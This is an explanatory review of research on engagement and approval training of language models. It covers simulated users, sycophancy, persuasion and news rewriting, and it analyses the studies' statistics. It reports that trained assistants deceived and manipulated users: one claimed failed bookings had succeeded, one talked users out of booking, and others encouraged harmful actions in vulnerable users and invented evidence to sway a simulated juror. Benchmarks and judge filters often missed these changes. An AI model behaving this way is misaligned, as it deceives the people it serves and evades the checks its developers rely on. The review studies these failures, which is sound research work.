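The starting model cleared 61% of the not-at-fault posters (H) and 34% of the at-fault ones (F), which gives d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes correspond to clearing about 79% of the not-at-fault posters and 49% of the at-fault ones. The assistant could still distinguish the two groups, but it had become more lenient with both.

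When the researchers revealed the users' goals during training, the assistant targeted its approval by goal instead. It cleared at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. This reproduces the targeting in the earlier study with a different model, training method and reward. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about that study, Carroll warned that any memory of a user can let a model exploit that person's weaknesses.

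### Spillover to other tasks

Williams and colleagues also tried each trained assistant on the tasks it hadn't trained on. This is one of the few direct tests of whether rewarding a model for positive feedback on some tasks changes its behavior on others. The table shows the average ratings.

| Training | Therapy, gameable users | Therapy, other users | Booking | Action advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
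| None (starting model) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Booking | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Action advice | 5.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Politics | 4.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

Some habits learned on one task spread strongly to others. Training on therapy conversations with only gameable users raised the assistant's rating on politics as much as training on politics did. Training on action advice produced most of the possible gain on booking tasks, and the researchers saw the resulting assistant consistently claim that failed bookings had succeeded. This fits other findings that reward hacking can spread between tasks.

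Training on booking or politics had little effect on behavior in the other tasks. The therapy and advice tasks covered more topics, which may have encouraged a more general habit, but the study didn't test that explanation. When only 2% of the simulated users were gameable, training on therapy had no clear effect on the other three tasks.

The answers' style could also have raised their ratings, so a higher rating doesn't prove that the answers became more harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured approval of at-fault posters directly and found a different kind of spillover. They trained on conversations in Chinese but tested single replies to English posts.

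### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three existing benchmarks on their assistants. A quiz test measures how much the assistant's accuracy changes when the user suggests that an answer is right or wrong. A feedback test measures how much its opinion of a poem, argument or solution changes when the user likes it, dislikes it or claims to have written it. A toxicity test measures the share of sentence openings that get at least one toxic completion out of 25. Lower scores are better on all three.

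| Training | Quiz | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The researchers concluded that the training often had no effect on these scores, which slightly understates its effect on the quiz results. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points in the starting model, 15 after therapy training and 17 after politics training. With 1,070 questions, differences this large are probably not due to chance. Rewarding support for harmful urges seems to have made the assistant more likely to accept false answers to ordinary quiz questions.

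Even so, few developers who saw a rise from 0.14 to 0.21 would suspect that the assistant was encouraging theft. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better than the starting model on every test, which is unsurprising because the benchmark prompts lacked the personal notes that triggered its harmful advice. Adding those notes would make a better test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard sycophancy tests didn't detect the change. Their Qwen models' scores on tests of factual sycophancy stayed within about 4 points of the starting model's, while approval of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. ELEPHANT's validation score, which measures warmth, didn't rise either. Their assistant had become more lenient with everyone, so a missing cue can't explain these results. They recommend tests that separate at-fault users from others and include requests for honesty.

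### Two remedies that disappointed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. In therapy conversations, it improved all three benchmark scores while the harmful advice remained, so a developer who relied on those scores might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

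The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a stricter cut-off on a five-point scale. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably across the tasks.

The filter removed most of the harmful conversations about therapy and politics, but the assistant still learned to give harmful answers. The more encouraging of the remaining conversations probably still earned better ratings, so training kept pushing the assistant in the same direction.

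In booking and action advice, the judge missed subtler problems. After filtering, the booking assistant stopped claiming success and began to talk users out of booking, a process Carroll compared to whack-a-mole. For example, it told someone interested in a film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The judge did not filter this out, even though its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

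Reading the assistant's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers asked it to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, 19 of 20 answers recommended a drug even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. The instructions for this test pressed the assistant to keep explaining its motives, so the reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice.

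The researchers applied both remedies while the harmful ratings were still shaping the assistant, so they didn't test whether the change would persist through later safety training without those ratings.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

Simulated users let researchers study dangerous training without exposing real people to it, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) likewise simulated audiences for public messages. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that always turn out well. They argue that this matters less if 2% of users are enough to teach a model harmful behavior, since a small minority of real users plausibly do reward harmful validation.

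That argument is reasonable, but it also depends on how consistent and how frequent the ratings are, not just on the share of gameable users. The simulated gameable users were unusually consistent, approving only of answers that supported the harmful action. Every simulated conversation also had a rating, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies. Real feedback would be sparser and noisier, though a popular chatbot would have far more conversations to learn from.

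Evidence about real users is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes reports of people in delusional spirals whose chatbots kept affirming their beliefs, even when the users expressed fear or doubt. Such users can clearly be vulnerable, but the reports don't show that they rated the replies highly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who notice flattery start using the chatbot only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating conversations, more of the remaining feedback could come from people who like being flattered.

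Zhang and colleagues' simulated users are more realistic in one respect, because the assistant usually didn't know what they wanted. The study's main result also held when the reward was a general rating of the conversation that didn't mention agreement. However, a language model played every user, and the effect appeared in models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers also checked publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models cleared a larger share of at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their starting models did. In one case, the share rose from 30% to 64%. The researchers had predicted that two of the models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. These models differ from their starting models in training data and method as well as reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of simulated approval.

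## Sales pitches, campaign messages and posts trained on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou asked simulated shoppers, voters and social media users to choose between two texts, then trained models to write texts like the winners. The trained models won slightly more often than their starting models. In most comparisons they also invented more figures, used more populist language or misdescribed more products. But many of these increases were small, and several disappeared with a second simulated audience.

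The paper came out in October 2025, and a later version added a test with human readers. According to a post on the blog Language Log, the name comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which Moloch stands for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

### How the audience trained the models

The starting models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, assistants with 8 billion parameters each. They had three tasks, with 1,024 training items per task:

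- In the sales task, the model wrote a one-paragraph pitch for a product listed on Amazon.
- In the election task, it wrote a short campaign statement from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress.
- In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post that should get as many likes as possible.

All three prompts also told the model to stay faithful to the source.

The model wrote two texts for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, each with a short biography based on a film character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person chose one text, and the majority decided the winner.

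El and Zou trained separate copies of each model in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* is a form of rejection sampling with two texts per item. If x is the prompt and y⁺ is the winning text, training minimises the average of

L_RFT = −log π(y⁺|x)

Here π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model writes the winning text. The loss falls as this probability rises and does not depend on the losing text.

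*Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of the two texts:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · Σₖ log π(tₖ | x, y₁, y₂)

In this formula, tₖ is audience member k's comment on the texts y₁ and y₂, and λ sets the weight of the second task. Unlike a vote, which only identifies the winner, a comment can show which parts of a text worked. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the comments, so this method also trains the model to imitate another assistant's writing.

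### Gains and harms

El and Zou measured the gain by comparing each trained model's texts head-to-head with those of its starting model. The excess win rate is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, so an excess of 7.5 points means it won 57.5% of the comparisons.

GPT-4o judged the harms, using a separate question for each:

- Misrepresentation follows the wording of the US law against unfair and deceptive trade practices.
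- Disinformation means that the text adds a number or statistic that isn't in the source.
- Populism means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
- Unsafe encouragement means that a post encourages or glamorises dangerous or illegal acts.

The table shows the percentage of texts with each harm, with the relative change in brackets. The excess win rates are listed with rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second.

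| Harm | Model | Excess win rate (points) | Starting model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
| | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
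| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) |
| | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) |
| | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |

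The rate of harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in Qwen's posts, where text feedback nearly tripled disinformation. Llama's posts also won more votes after training, but their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so pleasing this audience didn't require invented figures.

The size of the gain also did not reliably predict the size of the harm. In sales, Qwen gained almost nothing and had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, while Llama gained about 6 points with a much smaller rise. El and Zou plot some cases in which gains and harms went together, but they describe these cases as "cherry-picked" in the caption.

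Some of the harms are milder than their names suggest. For example, a news article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths. The starting model's post gave no number, the post after rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the post after text feedback gave 80, which counts as disinformation. A correct figure that the model remembered from its pretraining would also count, but a false claim without a number would not. Part of the increase may therefore come from more specific writing, which gives the model more chances to get a number wrong.

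The sales judge may miss ordinary false claims because it is asked whether a text recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct. That question suits advice to a seller better than a pitch that is itself deceptive. In the paper's example of a false claim, a pitch describes a watch case as silicone, although the product description doesn't mention silicone.

### The figures in the abstract

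The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method, Qwen with text feedback. The abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still pairs the figures this way.

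Pairing the figures correctly would not change the direction of the result. Llama with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales alongside the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. In elections, it gained 4.9 points alongside 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism.

The units are more misleading, because the gains are in percentage points and the harms are relative changes, which makes the harms look much larger. The "increase in sales" means simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand.

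*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, avoids both problems by reporting absolute rates for a single model and method. A commenter on the Language Log post mocked the "spurious precision" of the abstract's percentages, and the complaint is fair at least for sales. Across three runs, the starting model's misrepresentation rates were 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, and the trained model's were 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%. The whole 14.0% rise comes from a difference of about ten pitches in one run.

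### A second simulated audience

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. They assigned these attributes at random, so the audience didn't represent any real population. The table gives the resulting rates of harm in percent, with each model's figures in the order starting model, rejection fine-tuning, text feedback.

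| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | 1.17 → 1.27, 1.24 | 2.44 → 2.70, 3.58 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 6.58 → 5.79, 7.10 | 4.88 → 4.98, 4.98 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 23.92 → 29.79, 29.19 | 20.87 → 23.86, 24.38 |
| Disinformation in posts | 2.70 → 2.38, 4.79 | 5.86 → 4.39, 5.66 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.73 → 1.50, 1.66 | 1.30 → 1.20, 1.33 |

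Populism and misrepresentation rose again for both models and both methods. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by an average of about 6%. Disinformation in posts rose only for Qwen trained with text feedback.

Win rates rose more than with the first audience, by an average of 5.7 points compared with 3.8. If there were a bargain in which winning generally meant sacrificing honesty, the harms should have increased by more too, but only populism did. This is a serious problem for the idea of a bargain and fits the covariance account better, in which a harm grows only if the audience happens to prefer texts that contain it.

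The two tables also give a rough idea of the noise. The starting models hadn't trained on either audience, and their prompts didn't mention one, so their scores should match across the tables. But Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66% in one table and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. These differences, whether due to chance or to some unreported difference in the testing, are larger than many of the effects attributed to training.

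The paper's most striking number is a 189% increase in Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts after text feedback with one of the audiences. The increase with the other audience was 77%, but the final rate was 4.79% with both. The increases differed only because the starting rates did. Averaging the two starting rates gives an increase of about 120%, which is still large.

Populism is the most consistent result, rising in all eight comparisons by between 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points. It is also the harm least connected to honesty, since a populist phrase needn't be false.

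### Human readers and checks on the judges

In the later version of the paper, El and Zou tested whether real people share the simulated shoppers' preferences. They recruited 40 people through the survey platform Prolific, showed them pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from a starting model and one from a trained model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. After excluding two participants who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices, of which 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained model.

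They calculated a p-value of 0.00016 by treating every choice as independent. But about 19 people judged each pair, and readers tend to agree when one text is clearly better. By the formula used above for Meta's test of heart reactions, a correlation of about 0.15 between choices on the same pair would make the result statistically insignificant. The preference is plausible, but 49 products are weak evidence that it would hold for others.

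The test supports the gains but not the harms. People may have preferred the trained pitches for their style, so the test doesn't show that they liked the false claims. The survey also covered only sales pitches, so it provides no evidence on how people would react to the campaign statements or posts.

To check the GPT-4o judges, El and Zou labelled 20 texts by hand for each of the five harms, 10 positive and 10 negative. The judges' labels matched theirs on 18 of the 20 texts for four of the harms and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This is reasonable agreement, but samples this small can't establish accuracy for rare harms. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, those mistakes would make up most of a measured rate of 1.66%, and a test on ten harmless texts would probably include none of them. Such mistakes wouldn't create a difference between the starting and trained models unless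 training made harmless posts more likely to be wrongly flagged.

### What the study leaves open

El and Zou compared the trained models with the starting models, but not with models trained on randomly chosen texts. Training a model on its own writing might change it even if the audience had chosen at random. With text feedback, the comments written by GPT-4o-mini are another possible cause of any change.

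There is some reason to take this seriously. Picking one of two texts can at most double the rate of a trait, even if texts with the trait always win. But disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 2.4-fold after rejection fine-tuning with the first audience, more than perfect imitation of the winners would produce. The low starting rate in that comparison may explain the difference, but a control with randomly chosen winners would have settled the question.

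The study also doesn't test the race to the bottom that the abstract describes, because each trained model competed against an unchanged starting model. In a race, rivals would retrain in response to each other's texts, and the harms might grow, level off or change in kind.

The simulated audience had little reason to punish false claims, because it made one choice and was never shown that the watch case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise invented facts. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* also calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation. Adding personas would have limited benefit if GPT-4o-mini played them all.

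Nobody measured whether training made the models more or less positive, which is the largest gap in the evidence on default tendencies. One campaign example became more hostile, changing from a vague promise to defend the Constitution to an attack on the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. A single example can't establish a pattern, but a reward for votes may well favour anger over cheerfulness in politics, much as choosing BlenderBot replies that users would answer made the chatbot less friendly.

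The models had instructions to seek likes, votes or sales, so their persuasive tone wasn't a default tendency. Inventing figures is closer to a default tendency, because the models did it despite instructions to stick to the source.

Every harm the paper reports was on the task the model had been trained for, so the results are evidence of change on that task but not of spillover to others, though the subtitle uses the term "emergent misalignment", which usually refers to narrow training that causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Each task had its own trained copies, so El and Zou could have tested the sales model on campaign statements, as Williams and colleagues did with their four tasks, or asked it ordinary factual questions, but they didn't. They also didn't train the models further to see whether the changes lasted.

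El and Zou also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its win rate in sales rose by up to 8.1 points with the first audience. OpenAI's system rejected the election fine-tuning job as unsafe. The test measured only win rates, so it doesn't show whether a larger developer's model would develop the same harms.

### Training a model to change beliefs

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran a related experiment with a better test for invention. They used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror model gave a probability of conviction. The reward was

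r = (final probability − initial probability) + 0.1 · format score

The format score only encouraged the right layout, so the prosecutor could earn almost all of its reward by swaying the juror, whether or not its claims were in the evidence.

Wei and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. The simulated juror started at a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 and the larger one by 0.37; after training, both raised it by 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, a very large change compared with the few extra pitches per thousand in *Moloch's Bargain*. Wei and colleagues applied the reward throughout training instead of through a choice between two texts, and a sceptical juror may have left more room for strong claims to raise the probability.

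To see which tactics went with success, they also measured the correlation between each of 42 tactics and the juror's final probability in 8,800 conversations from the starting models, after removing differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change its belief and inventing evidence had some of the highest correlations and grew most in training, roughly as the covariance formula predicts. Logical argument also correlated with success, so the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways to win.

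The trained models also invented more claims in two persuasion tasks that were not part of the training, one about selling a house and one about nutrition. These tasks were similar to the training, though, because both asked the model to persuade someone. No one has tested whether the same models would become less accurate in ordinary conversation.

Some of the inventions were not deliberate. Wei and colleagues took claims that the models had invented and asked the models whether each was a fact about the case. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did. The models also made more errors when asked during the simulated trial, just before the argument that had contained the claim, than when asked outside the trial. So the training seems to have made the models worse at recognising invented claims, as well as making them invent more. An extra training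 exercise made them almost perfect at spotting false claims, but they used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

Fine-tuning on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini before the persuasion training initially reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one. Most of this benefit faded during 100 steps of training on the persuasion reward.

A direct penalty worked better. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic reduced the number of such tactics by 55–57% after 200 steps. However, the models' success in moving the juror rose by only 26–27%, compared with 76% and 132% in the main experiment, which used no penalty and a plainer prompt. Combining the penalty with honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance between persuading the juror and avoiding misaligned tactics. Because the same Qwen model played the juror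 and identified the tactics, some of the reduction may come from wording that this model fails to flag.

### Competition without training

Models can make false claims under competitive pressure even without further training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), competing AI agents ran businesses and emailed one another. A classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were low on stock or had just received one. The emails became less common over time, and their frequency was unrelated to how capable the model was.

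*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in a simulated marketplace. Language models wrote product listings after seeing their rivals' listings and only some of the product's true attributes. Even when told to be honest, they invented attributes in 63–80% of listings under competitive pressure, depending on the model.

The difference from the 1–3% in *Moloch's Bargain* must come largely from the setup, since the marketplace study counted any untrue added attribute and deliberately left gaps for the models to fill. Even so, a developer who finds false claims in a model's sales pitches can't assume that engagement training put them there without running the same test on the starting model, under the same pressure.

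The marketplace study also tested a platform that lowered a seller's rating when complaints exceeded the number expected from mistaken buyers. A lower rating reduced later sales. When a model's rating fell, it received a short reminder to reconsider what might have hurt its sales. The models then invented far fewer attributes, while models whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote continued to invent them. A control with placebo reminders suggested that the extra text alone wasn't responsible. The models' weights never changed, so this isn't evidence about training, but it makes it more plausible that a reward that includes later complaints would produce fewer false claims than one based on a single vote.

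## News articles, notices and posts tuned for clicks and reactions

Engagement training can also make a model less positive if its audience responds better to a different tone. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in a simulated social network, where an initially cheerful model learned to write negative posts for users with negative opinions. Experiments with real headlines suggest that readers click slightly more on negative wording. However, the companies that have used real clicks to train their models or choose among their outputs mostly reported clicks and visits, not tone.

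### Cheerful and hostile audiences in a simulated network

Coppolillo and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to complete the phrase "Cats are the most...". A sentiment classifier gave each completed post a score s between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). Each simulated user had an opinion x on the same scale, and engaged with a post that reached them if

|s − x| ≤ 0.2

The post then reached that user's followers and kept spreading until nobody new engaged. The reward combined a readability score with the number of users who engaged.

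For example, a user with an opinion of 0.1 engages only with posts that score 0.3 or less. If everyone in a community has an opinion close to 0.1, a gushing post about cats that scores 0.95 gets no response, while a complaint about cats could reach most of the community.

The researchers trained the model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update, and added a KL penalty. They trained it separately for networks where opinions were mostly positive, mostly negative, neutral or evenly spread. They also varied how tightly the users clustered and where the model's account sat in the network.

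The researchers tracked sentiment from the starting model onwards, so this is the most direct test of whether the positive default survives. With positive audiences, the posts stayed positive and quickly reached about as many users as possible. With negative audiences, the posts became negative and engagement rose well above the starting model's level. With the other audiences, sentiment also moved towards whatever spread furthest. In a few networks, training hadn't settled after 80 steps, and the researchers think this was partly because the model started out so positive.

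The researchers found a similar pattern in a network of 7,589 Twitter users who had discussed Brexit, where an opinion of 1 meant "Leave" and 0 meant "Remain". The model learned to engage the Leave community quickly and the Remain community more slowly. The researchers had to train on the two communities separately because, in early runs on the whole network, the model wrote for the positive users, which they attribute to those users' prominence. The model's own positivity may also have contributed, since a model that rarely writes negative posts gets little training signal that they would also do well.

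The simulation makes tone unusually important, though. For a given network and position of the model in it, the sentiment score alone determines how far a post spreads. Real people can like a post because it is funny or useful, whatever its tone. So the experiment shows that fairly short training can overcome a positive default, but not that real audiences would reward a model for being less positive.

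The simulation also treats a negative tone as opposition to the topic, but people can support a cause angrily. For example, one of the real Leave tweets in the paper includes the complaint that "our democracy is broken".

To check the simulation, the researchers compared its predictions with the retweet counts of the most popular Brexit tweets. They report a close fit (R² = 0.86), but they drew the line with a method that sets outliers aside. Actual retweets also rose by only about four for every 100 additional users the simulation predicted would engage.

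The trained model reached about as many users as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B when the audience was positive, and many more when it wasn't. The larger models received only the same unfinished sentence, with no description of the audience, so their poor results suggest that they write positively by default, not that they can't write for hostile readers. Telling them to criticise cats might have removed much of the difference.

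The paper shows sentiment only as curves, so the exact size of the change is unclear. The researchers call their model "the 2B version of Gemma", which could mean the pretrained model or the assistant that Google released with it. They didn't test whether the negative posts were toxic. Each run used a single unfinished sentence, so the model may have learned only to finish that sentence differently. Testing it on an ordinary request, such as advice on adopting a cat, would have shown whether it had become more negative in general.

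### Negative words and clicks

Whether a real audience would push a model in this direction depends on what that audience rewards. The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors tested several headlines for each story on randomly chosen readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

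In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word increased the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so per 100,000 views, one negative word would add about 32 clicks to the usual 1,390, and one positive word would remove about 14. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers had no obvious reason to prefer negative headlines.

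The type of negativity mattered too. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, those associated with joy or fear reduced them, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. A model trained on these clicks might therefore write sadder text, but not angrier or more alarming text.

Upworthy randomly assigned readers to headlines, but its editors chose the words, so headlines with negative words may also have had more conflict or suspense. That could explain some of their success. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but that wouldn't remove differences in suspense. Counting words is also a crude way to measure tone. Their method counted "kind" as positive in "kind of important".

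Each positive or negative word has a small effect compared with the other differences between headlines. In one test, a headline about a "fake agency" that shows how "ridiculous" some people are had a click rate of 0.65%. Another headline for the same story, whose writer "laughed" about a threat to "our favorite superheroes", had a click rate of 0.41%. The first rate is 59% higher, far more than the average effect of a few such words.

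The covariance formula gives a rough idea of how much such a preference could change a model. Suppose 20% of the model's headlines contain a negative word, the reward is the logarithm of the click rate, and the word's only advantage is the 2.3% increase in clicks. With β = 1, training would raise the share to 20.4%. With much stronger training (β = 0.05), it would reach about 28%. Real click data are noisy, and a reward model could exaggerate the preference or miss it.

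*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people also tend to share negative articles. Fear and anger seem to matter more for sharing than they did for clicks, and Robertson and colleagues suggest this is because sharing, unlike clicking, shows other people what someone has read. A reward based on shares could therefore also push a model towards negative writing, but favour different emotions from a reward based on clicks.

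Meta's heart reactions favoured warm, affectionate replies, while Upworthy's clicks favoured sad headlines. People may click on a sad headline just because they want to know what went wrong.

### Rewriting news to be more engaging

Text can also become more politically divisive without becoming more negative. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically polarising they were. Among articles on similar topics, those rated one point more engaging were rated about 1.1 points more polarising. Human ratings of about 1,000 articles showed a weaker relationship, with a slope of about 0.7.

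The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write a more engaging and a less engaging version of every article. They first trained Llama 3 8B to write like the more engaging versions, then used DPO to make it prefer the more engaging version of each article over the less engaging one.

They tested the result on 983 other articles, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. The rewritten articles scored 2.57 points higher on engagement and 1.75 points higher on polarisation than the originals.

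In one example, the original article reported that the Capitol's doctor lacked enough coronavirus tests for returning senators, while the White House tested its staff often. The rewritten version called this a "startling revelation" and the doctor's warning a "chilling message". It also turned a reporter's paraphrase of a historian into a direct quotation. The researchers say their checks ruled out hallucination as a concern, but this example suggests the checks missed at least one kind of invention that would matter to a newspaper.

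The training pairs probably exaggerated the link between engagement and polarisation. The average polarisation score was 5.89 for the more engaging versions, 5.53 for the originals and 3.09 for the less engaging versions. So the model was learning to prefer lively, fairly divisive articles over much less divisive ones that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be dull. The researchers also left out articles whose polarisation ratings were identical, which removed examples that might have taught the model to be engaging without being more divisive. Real readers' choices between two competently written articles might teach it something quite different.

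Comparing the rewrites with the original articles also doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Llama might write more polarising articles than the *Times* even without DPO, especially after the first round of training on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have needed to score rewrites from the model just before DPO.

### Adding a second goal

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan also trained a version of the model to be engaging without being too polarising. They first trained a separate model to prefer the less polarising version of each article. They used this model to calculate a score, p, that is higher for less polarising text. They then trained the main model to minimise the average of

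L = −log σ( [D − w₂ · (p(y⁺) − p(y⁻))] / w₁ )

- y⁺ is the more engaging version of an article and y⁻ is the less engaging one.
- D measures how far training has shifted the model towards y⁺ and away from y⁻. It equals β·log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β·log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)), where π₀ is the model just before this stage.
- w₁ and w₂ are the weights on engagement and on avoiding polarisation, which add up to 1.
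- σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If w₂ is zero, this is the ordinary DPO loss. If the engaging version is much more polarising, p(y⁺) − p(y⁻) is negative, so subtracting it makes the loss smaller, and the pair pushes the model less towards the engaging version. A pair has its full effect when the more engaging version is no more polarising than the other.

With equal weights, the rewritten articles scored 2.13 points higher than the originals on engagement and 0.80 points higher on polarisation. So the model kept 83% of the gain in engagement with less than half of the increase in polarisation. Giving engagement a smaller weight also weakens that part of the training, but this probably doesn't fully explain the smaller increase in polarisation. If polarisation had fallen only in proportion to engagement, the increase would have been about 1.45 points.

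The researchers' analysis of writing techniques suggests how this was possible. In the original articles, a strong opening and a clear narrative best predicted engagement, while provocative language and a lack of balance best predicted polarisation. The model trained for two goals wrote with less provocative language and more balance than the one trained only for engagement.

Increasing the weight on polarisation further was less useful. Across nine versions of the model, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced polarisation by about 0.6 points but also lowered engagement by about 1.1.

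The model's starting point made more difference. When the researchers first trained Llama on less polarising rewrites instead of more engaging ones, the two-goal model reduced polarisation by 0.78 points compared with the originals and barely changed engagement. This fits the formula for ideal training, in which the result depends on both the reward and what the model already tends to write.

None of these scores came from readers' clicks or reading time. The judges rated how polarising the articles were, not how positive, and a flattering profile of a politician can be polarising. The study therefore shows that training for perceived engagement can make articles more divisive, much as training on simulated votes made El and Zou's models more populist. It does not show that such training makes articles less positive.

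### Nextdoor's email subject lines

*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that used real clicks. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, sends emails that each feature a single post. The company had always used the first few words of the post as the subject line, and wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write a better one.

At first, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" for a post about keeping chickens. This got only 56% as many clicks as the post's own opening, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". The researchers thought ChatGPT's version looked like marketing. An assistant's default enthusiasm seems to have put people off here, although the two lines also differ in other ways.

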